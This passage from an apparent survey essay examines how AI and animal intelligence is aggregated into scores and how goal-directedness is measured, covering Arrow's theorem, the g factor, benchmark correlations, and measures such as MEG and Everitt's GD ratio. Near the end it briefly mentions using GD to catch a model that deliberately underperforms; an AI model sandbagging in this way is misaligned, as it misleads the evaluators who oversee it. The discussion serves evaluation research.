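|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Arithmetic mean, 60% language | 6.2 | 5 | 4.8 |
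| Arithmetic mean, 40% language | 4.8 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 4.2 | 5 | 4.2 |

With equal weights, B ranks last by the arithmetic mean and first by the geometric mean. Adding the scores lets a strength fully offset a weakness, while multiplying them penalises imbalance. The geometric mean therefore suits abilities that are of little use without each other, such as a delivery robot's ability to understand an address and its ability to find it.

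Lowering the weight on language from 60 to 40 per cent swaps the ranks of A and C. No weighting puts B first on the arithmetic mean. A beats B when language has more than 3/7 of the weight, and C beats B when it has less than 4/7. These ranges overlap, so at least one of A and C is always ahead of B. If B scored 6 on both tests, it would come first with equal weights.

A partial order ranks one system above another when the first does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. The first system then has the higher weighted arithmetic mean under any positive weights. If it did worse on even one ability, a large enough weight on that ability would give it the lower mean. The partial order therefore keeps exactly those comparisons that do not depend on the weights.

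The more strongly abilities are correlated, the less the choice of weights matters. Suppose one researcher counts language three times as much as navigation and another does the reverse, after both scores are scaled to have the same spread. If the correlation between the two abilities is r, the correlation between the researchers' totals is (6 + 10r) / (10 + 6r). When the abilities are independent, this is 0.6, so the researchers will often disagree about which of two systems ranks higher. It rises to 0.85 when r is 0.5 and to 0.97 when r is 0.9, so they will seldom disagree except about systems with similar totals.

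### What Arrow's theorem adds

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The philosophers D’Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply the theorem to words such as "healthy" and "intelligent" by treating each dimension as a voter. For abilities, the conditions are:

1. Only the order of the systems on each ability counts, not the size of the gaps.
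2. The overall ranking covers every pair of systems, allowing ties, and never runs in a circle.
3. The method works for every possible combination of scores.
4. A system that is higher on every ability ranks higher overall.
5. The ranking of two systems depends only on their own scores.
6. No single ability always overrules the rest.

With three or more systems and at least two abilities, no method meets all six conditions. Majority voting, for example, breaks the second. Suppose system P scores (3, 1, 2) on three abilities, Q scores (2, 3, 1) and R scores (1, 2, 3). P beats Q on two of the three abilities, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so there is no overall winner.

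One way out is to leave some pairs unranked, which leads back to the partial order. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this leaves out too many pairs to match how people use such words. Another is to measure the abilities on richer scales than ordinal ones, since the theorem assumes that only order matters. The arithmetic mean can be used if the abilities are on interval scales and a point of language is comparable with a point of navigation. The second requirement is hard to meet. If the same navigation test were marked out of 100, C's total would be 92 and A's only 29. The geometric mean doesn't need a common unit, so this change would not affect its ranking, but it does need a true zero. Adding 10 to every score in the table, which an interval scale allows, moves B from first place to last by geometric mean.

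Even with better scales, someone must still decide how much weight each ability gets. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons such as "more intelligent than" are usually vague. A comparison is clear when every acceptable weighting gives the same ranking, and borderline when acceptable weightings disagree. This allows more rankings than a partial order does, because some weightings are unreasonable for a given purpose. If everyone agrees that language should count for between 55 and 70 per cent, A clearly ranks above C, although C is much better at navigation.

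Combining abilities into one number is also difficult when some have only ordinal scales and others have richer ones. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya rules out seemingly plausible ways of combining such a mixture. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a conception of measurement.

Both theorems show that calculating a single score requires adding something to the rankings, such as a common unit or a judgement of importance, but neither shows that the score is meaningless. How much the addition matters is an empirical question. D'Ambrosio and Hedden say that people with extremely high verbal ability and extremely poor spatial reasoning may be so unusual that a scoring method could ignore them.

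### Correlations in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this. Researchers have since found the same positive correlations in many populations. They usually summarise them with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. General factors calculated from different sets of tests also correlate above 0.95 with each other, so the ranking of people depends little on which broad set of tests a psychologist uses.

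The correlations do not show that g is a single thing in the brain. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause, and lists several theories in which it is only a summary. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that correlations would appear if each test drew on many small processes and different tests shared some of them. Suppose people differ independently in 100 such processes and each test draws equally on a random 50. Two tests then share about 25 processes and have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten tests, the first component would account for about 55 per cent of the variation, which is in the middle of the range found in people, even though the model includes no general ability.

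For ranking people, the correlations between abilities matter more than their cause, and they hold whether Spearman or Thomson was right about it. But these correlations were found within one species and may not hold across species. People with longer arms usually have longer legs, but this doesn't help predict the length of a kangaroo's arms from its legs. Evidence from people therefore gives little support for a scale that includes crows, amoebas and language models.

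### Ladders and factors in animals

In 1969 the comparative psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised their colleagues for ranking living species on a single ladder, with fish near the bottom and humans at the top. Evolution branches, so goldfish, frogs, rats, cats and monkeys are not stages of one lineage. Cats did not descend from rats, and the ancestors of today's goldfish have been evolving for as long as ours have. Differences along such a series therefore do not show how intelligence evolved. Hodos and Campbell's argument still allows species to be compared on one ability, such as running speed, but it removes the main reason to expect every ability to produce the same order.

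Research on general ability within other species has given mixed results. Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice. But Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, reported in 2010 that both species had a separate factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one other factor, and the children had two others, one for physical problems and one for social problems.

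Comparisons between primate species give more support to a single dimension. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species, and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species. Species with high counts in one category tended to have high counts in the others, and one factor accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation. The method compares species on natural behaviour instead of artificial tests, but some kinds of behaviour are easier to notice and report than others, and one act can count in more than one category. For example, a chimpanzee that invents a tool for reaching termites would add to the counts for innovation, tool use and the extraction of hidden food.

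The broadest experiment tested a much narrower ability, self-control. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues reported results from 567 animals of 36 species, including apes, monkeys, birds, rodents and elephants. In one task, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to keep going round to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the other task, the animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched the experimenter move the food to another and had to resist returning to the first.

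Absolute brain size predicted a species' performance better than brain size relative to the body. But two years later, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the transparent tube test to three members of the crow family. Ravens succeeded on every trial and did about as well as great apes, whose brains are many times larger. So a single predictor that worked well across the original sample failed badly for a group that the sample hardly covered. The tasks also tested only one kind of self-control, so even a perfect ranking on them would not have ranked species by intelligence.

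### Correlations between AI benchmarks

Krakauer applied Spearman's approach to AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analyses used four or five benchmarks. The four covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, and the fifth added graduate-level science. Among the eight benchmarks with enough shared data, all correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82.

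The share of variation in the first component fell over time:

| Models released | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| After September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | Too few models |

Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models became more specialised once developers moved from simply building larger models to training some of them to reason at length or use tools. The 64 per cent figure is very weak evidence for this. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60 per cent on average, because so few models can differ in only a few ways. Krakauer also notes that the sample is too small to test.

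The fall from 92 to 77 per cent rests on more data, though still only seven models in each period. Rising scores may be a simpler explanation. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and as models approach the top of a benchmark, the differences between them shrink. Chance errors then make up more of the remaining variation and weaken the correlations, even if no model has specialised. No second factor passed Krakauer's statistical test in any group large enough to test.

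Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, and the mean correlation was −0.24, which Krakauer takes as evidence of trade-offs between abilities. But the subtraction itself produces most of this effect. The component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. Five sets of remainders that vary equally and add up to zero have a mean correlation of exactly −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate science at 0.59, and school arithmetic correlated with programming at 0.53.

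AI models also differ from people in that newer ones are usually better at everything, which alone produces positive correlations between test scores. After Krakauer removed a steady trend over time, the first component's share of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Other samples give lower figures. Krakauer puts the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) at 66 per cent of the variation across 591 models. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call this factor "achievement", since models may do well because of what they have learned, not because they are good at solving new problems.

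Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes a more varied set of benchmarks. The first component accounted for only about half of the variation in scores, and a second was on the border of statistical significance. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

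Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. A better test would be whether general capability predicts success on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, though outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

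The number of factors a study finds also depends on its subjects and tests. The *ADELE technical blog* compares studies that found one, two or three factors in language models, and attributes the disagreement mainly to the studies testing different models and using narrow selections of benchmarks.

### Generality and capability

A high total score can come from doing fairly well everywhere or extremely well in a few areas. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that evaluators should measure generality directly, as the breadth and reliability of performance across tasks, instead of "intelligence". Researchers had proposed a way to do this in 2021, using task difficulty to separate how general a system is from how capable it is.

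They start with a graph of a system's success rate, ψ, at each level of difficulty, h. Capability is the area under the graph:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

The spread measures how far the graph departs from a sharp step, in which the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S, and a normalised version runs from −1 to 1. On tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10, three systems with the same capability can have very different generality.

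| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5 and none above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

If tasks are spread evenly over the range, all three systems have an average success rate of 50 per cent. The sharp step gets the most credit because a general system of modest ability fails only when tasks become too hard. Its successes are therefore easier to predict than those of a system with a blind spot, which fails even easy tasks of some kind.

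The researchers tried the measure on people, animals and machines. When 496 people attempted 23 mazes, the mean normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13 per cent scored below zero, meaning they failed more on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3 per cent of the variation, yet some individuals were very general. This is possible because a factor describes how scores vary across a group, whereas generality in this sense describes one individual.

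In a test where the task was to continue a series of letters, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. They solved some hard series that followed such progressions but failed easy ones that did not. In an image recognition experiment, humans had the highest capability and generality. Humans and macaques reliably recognised the least distorted images, but none of the six artificial neural networks did. Ten rats had low generality in a test of telling new odours from up to 72 earlier ones, because the number of odours they had to remember hardly predicted whether they would succeed.

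The measure needs no weights for separate abilities, but it needs a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale can affect the results much as weights would. When the researchers compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, a neural network was the most capable on one scale and a much simpler statistical method on another. A pocket calculator looks very specialised if difficulty means difficulty for people, but much less so if it means the number of computing steps a task takes. The measure also covers generality only across the tasks in the test. A chess program that solved every easy chess problem and no hard ones would get a perfect score for generality on a test made up of chess problems.

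### Whether general intelligence exists

Some researchers think the idea of general intelligence is mistaken, and one of their arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. Roughly, the theorem states that all methods of searching or learning do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose there are three kinds of berry, each either safe or poisonous, and a learner finds out about two of them and has to predict the third. Two of the eight possible combinations fit whatever the learner has found out, and the third berry is safe in one and poisonous in the other. If every combination counts equally, any rule for predicting the third berry is right half the time.

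Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, conclude that an intelligence good at everything is impossible. They also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks should outperform it.

The no free lunch theorem applies only if all possible problems count equally, including the vast majority that have no pattern. In the real world, similar berries tend to have similar effects, so some methods of learning work better than others. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives more weight to simple environments, so it can rank agents without contradicting the theorem. The argument from resources also assumes that effort on one task does not help with others, but learning to read makes a person better at many other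 tasks. The theorem therefore supports the claim that every broad score needs weights, but it does not show that broad scores are useless.

In December 2025 two of the best-known figures in AI argued publicly about this dispute. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

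Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines, or general-purpose computers. With enough data, he said, such a system is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory". On chess, he thought it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

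Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answered in February 2026 that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also described Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, as good only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that beats him. They proposed that AI research should aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at any important task, and should measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

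Hassabis was describing what a system could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun was describing what it can do with limited ones, so both could be right. Neither description gives a useful graded measure. An ordinary laptop with enough added memory can run any program, so the ability to compute anything in principle does not distinguish a laptop from a person. If the standard is the fraction of all possible problems that a system can handle, people and thermostats both score practically zero. A graded comparison has to specify a range of tasks and a limit on resources. By that measure, people are far more general than thermostats, whether or not they are fully general.

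### A score that predicts without describing everything

The best defence of a single score is that it can be useful without being a complete description. Ho and colleagues, who combine results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, say that no single number captures everything a model can do. They used one for simplicity, then checked how well it predicted other results. It predicted benchmark scores fairly well and accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a typical 62 per cent for a single benchmark. One mathematics benchmark accounted for 97 per cent, but only about ten models had both a score on it and a time horizon, and a close fit is easier to get with so few.

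In people, too, test scores are useful partly because they predict other outcomes. Pothos and Widdows cite studies in which test scores predict academic success, job performance, health and even length of life. These predictions would be just as useful if Thomson's many small processes explained the correlations between tests.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that a collection of benchmarks cannot establish general intelligence, because the tests do not all measure the same property. They add that a system may score low because it lacks an ability or only because its training never covered the material. Both points weigh against treating the total score as a measure of one property of the system, but much less against using it to predict results on similar tests, which requires only that the relationship between the scores stays stable.

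That relationship is least reliable for systems unlike those used to calculate the score. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its capability index and individual benchmarks, but the lowest was 0.46. The index includes each benchmark's results, which tends to raise these correlations. A buyer choosing a model for office work might start with the index, but someone who needs a model to interpret medical images should test it on medical images.

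## Agency as how well a goal predicts behaviour

A capability score is useful to the extent that it predicts what a system can do. Dennett applied a similar standard to agency. He argued that people are justified in taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires, to the extent that this helps them predict its behaviour. People taking the physical stance instead predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and the way it is built. Researchers have since turned Dennett's idea into several measures of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system organises its behaviour to bring about some outcome.

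*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses examples from Dennett, including a falling stone and a thermostat. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola instead of some other path. Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. Dennett considered it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

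The third example, from Orseau and colleagues, is the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short and still lets anyone who knows the game predict a lot about its next move. This program only reacts to the position on the board, so the intentional stance can suit a system very well even if the system does no planning.

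### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation with Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence under each of two hypotheses into a probability for each hypothesis. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description specifies a goal and works out which actions would serve it. If the two kinds of description are equally likely at the start,

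P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed actions and M_d is the probability that the device descriptions give to them. If the observed actions are three times as probable on the agent descriptions, the result is 3/4.

To test this, the researchers moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves for each, which gives about 280 trillion possible devices. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and took a best route to it, apart from some proportion of mistakes. The numbers in the table are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better description, and a difference of 1 means that the better description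 made the behaviour about 2.7 times as probable.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
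| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The results mostly match what a person watching the triangle would say. In the fifth case, the agent description did well only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. With a fixed goal, it scored 92.1, which was worse than the device description.

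The probability that a system is an agent does not measure its degree of agency, however, just as a doctor's 99 per cent certainty that a patient has an infection does not measure how severe the infection is. In the triangle's trips to the balloons, the odds in favour of the agent description were about 940 to 1 for the direct route and almost 100,000 to 1 for the wasteful one, because the longer, more difficult journey provided more evidence. The probability also changes with the length of observation. If every step is 1.2 times as probable on the agent description, the probability of agency is 86 per cent after 10 steps and 99.99 per cent after 50, even though the system's degree of agency has not changed.

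The probability also does not show whether either description is good. For the random walk, Orseau and colleagues calculated a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device, but only because the device description predicted its moves less badly than the agent description. Both did worse than simply giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, which yields a negative log-likelihood of 138.6 for the same 100 steps.

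Ideally, the comparison would include every computable device and give more weight to those with shorter programs, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. But a device's program can contain a general-purpose planner together with a goal. Any agent can therefore be described as a device, with a description longer only by the length of the planner, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour agency. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that also penalise long computations, so that a device containing a planner is penalised for the computation the planner needs.

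### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use random guessing as the baseline instead of a device. They measure how much better than this baseline someone can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. They represent the goal by a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it serves the goal.

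The main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can see which side it is on, and then goes left or right. The utility function is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

The first step is to work out what behaviour this goal predicts. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a mouse could have, because if they predicted that the mouse always goes to the cheese, one mistake would refute the hypothesis. For each level, they use the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

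For a single decision, these policies all have the form

P(action) = e^(β × U(action)) / Σ e^(β × U),

where U is the expected utility of an action and the sum covers all the available actions. The number β expresses how reliably the system chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes.

The second step is to find the β that best predicts what the system does. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula then gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8 for going to the cheese and 0.2 for going away.

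The last step is to score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and to subtract the score of a random guess:

- The goal-based prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- A random guess scores ln ½ = −0.69.
- The difference, −0.50 − (−0.69), is 0.19.

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. For a series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues add up the differences:

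MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of actions available at each decision.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The scores do not rise in proportion to the success rate. An 80 per cent success rate is 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfection, but its score is only 28 per cent of the maximum.

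The bottom half of the table mirrors the top half because β can be negative, which makes the formula favour the worse action. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always reaches it, and it needs to know just as well where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the measure's purpose, which is to capture how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. Anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when a system does worse than random, which would give the cheese-avoiding mouse −0.69.

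Multiplying the utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it does not change the MEG score. This matters because the size of the utilities is arbitrary, and +2 and −2 describe the mouse's preference just as well as +1 and −1. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would improve the prediction score for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its preference had not changed. MEG fits β to the behaviour, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and the predictions stay the same.

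A system also scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. A cockerel may crow every morning just before sunrise, but the sun rises whether it crows or not. The sunrise is equally likely under every policy the cockerel could follow, so the goal of producing one does not help predict when it crows.

### Why bigger problems allow higher scores

A system that acts at random always has a MEG of zero, the lowest possible. The highest possible MEG is the sum of ln n over all the decisions, and a system reaches it by following a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy. The maximum therefore grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each. A mouse that makes ten choices with 80 per cent accuracy scores 1.9 nats, nearly three times the score of a mouse that makes one perfect choice. A thermostat that makes 60 correct decisions in an hour about whether to heat would score about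 42 nats if each was the only best choice.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random. Larger problems offer more chances to collect such evidence, so scores from different problems are not comparable as degrees of agency. Dividing each score by its maximum would help, but the perfect thermostat and the perfect mouse would then both score 1, and the score would not reflect how many times a system had to choose well.

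The score also depends on how hard the goal is. More policies succeed at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when they enlarged it to two, three and four squares in each direction.

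In the same experiments, they also calculated the score without specifying the goal, using a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. These scores stayed between 32 and 35 whatever the size of the goal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route well. The search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound. With the one-square goal, the search gave a score of 34.3, although the true goal gives 37.8.

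Mistakes had a surprisingly large effect. A policy that moved at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the true goal. The likely reason is that the best β is the one whose policy gets the same average utility as the agent, and random steps beside a cliff lose so much utility that only a fairly random policy does as badly. Another utility function, found by the neural network, predicted the same agent much better and scored 26.1. An agent can therefore have a low MEG for a goal it pursues most of the time, if its mistakes don't fit the formula's model of mistakes.

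MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about more distant goals. If a squirrel's choices in autumn affect how well it eats in winter only through the nuts it has stored by November, its score for the November stores must be at least as high as its score for winter food. An observer can therefore find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting for winter. But the observer cannot tell from a high score for the stores how far ahead the squirrel's goal lies, which Levin's cognitive light cone is meant to measure.

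An earlier yes-or-no definition, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if it adapts to changes in how its environment works. MacDermott and colleagues object that the result depends on how a researcher draws the causal diagram, so the same mouse can be an agent in one diagram and not in another. They also think a continuous measure is closer to Dennett's view. They concede that the earlier definition covers behaviour in changed circumstances, while MEG covers only the circumstances in which the system has been acting.

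### A classifier in place of a named goal

MEG requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, and calculating it for large systems may be impractical. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a cheaper method that does not require anyone to name a goal. They generate one set of policies at random. For a second set, they make up random reward functions and find a nearly optimal policy for each. The goal-directedness of a policy is then

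G = P(policy | second method) / P(policy | first method).

If the two sets are the same size, we can calculate this ratio from the output of a program trained to tell them apart. If the program gives a policy a 90 per cent chance of coming from the second set, G is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

In artificial problems with ten states and four actions, the best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with a high G stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera then tried a version on the language model Llama 2 7B, training copies of it on mathematics problems with feedback on one, ten or all of the word fragments in each text. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could put the three kinds in the right order, even when it had been trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as similar to a rare reward, which requires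 looking ahead. The analogy is loose, and the classifier may have detected the training method itself. G is also a ratio of probabilities, so like the agent-or-device calculation it measures the strength of the evidence for goal-directedness.

### How fully a system uses its abilities

A mouse with a poor sense of smell can score low on MEG however hard it tries to find the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures mix up goal-directedness with capability in this way. They define it instead as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

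GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

The ratio is 0 if the system performs at random and 1 if it fully uses its abilities. It is negative if the system does worse than random, and a value above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

Suppose two models each have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. The first model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm but reaches only 17 cm, so its GD is 2/3. The second measures less accurately and reaches 16.5 cm, the most it could with those measurements, so its GD is 1. The second model is more goal-directed, even though its tower is lower. Because the formula divides one difference by another, the result is the same in centimetres and inches.

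The difficult part is to find out what a system's abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that they could divide into smaller ones, all in a simulated world of three to five blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
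| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers, despite random interference and distracting text from Wikipedia |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance |

Each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. Models could measure as often as they liked, and averaging four measurements halves the error. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each run they added errors of the same size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. The average of these tower heights is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully during the tower task as it did when measuring was the only task.

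Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on information gathering or the combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it might have been due to chance. A critic in the online discussion *GDM paper* puts these two above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent.

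The models fell short mostly because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Long conversations can also make language models less accurate. To test whether this caused the shortfall, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so conversation length was not the main cause.

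High performance and high goal-directedness (GD) often did not occur together. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers to order almost perfectly when that was the only task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their GD was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also imperfect at the larger task, but they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted.

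The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that GD measures a fairly stable property of a model, at least on tasks with blocks. GD was also hard to change through prompting. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

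The method assumes that models make a full effort on the smaller tasks. Everitt and colleagues think short tasks require less goal-directedness, which is plausible, but the ratio can detect only a drop in effort between the short tasks and the long one. A model that is equally careless on both would appear less able than it is and could get a GD of 1. The ratio also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring early because it is pursuing that goal instead.

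The critic in *GDM paper* adds that the best models of early 2025 scored so close to 1 that the test could not show whether later models are more goal-directed. The test might still help catch a model that deliberately underperforms, because its GD would be unexpectedly low. Harder tasks would leave more room for improvement, but they would also have to divide into smaller tasks whose results predict performance on the whole task.

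*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' ratings of their own motivation, given before and after each task, with the models' effort, their performance and which of two tasks they chose.

### Mistakes that make sense on a wrong map

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time.

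The model made optimal moves about 97 per cent of the time on grids 7 squares wide, and 79 per cent of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. It reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

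The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were about 70 to 75 per cent accurate. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but located walls poorly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the reconstructed grid. If the reconstruction shows how the model represented the grid, more than half of its mistakes were sensible attempts to reach the goal.

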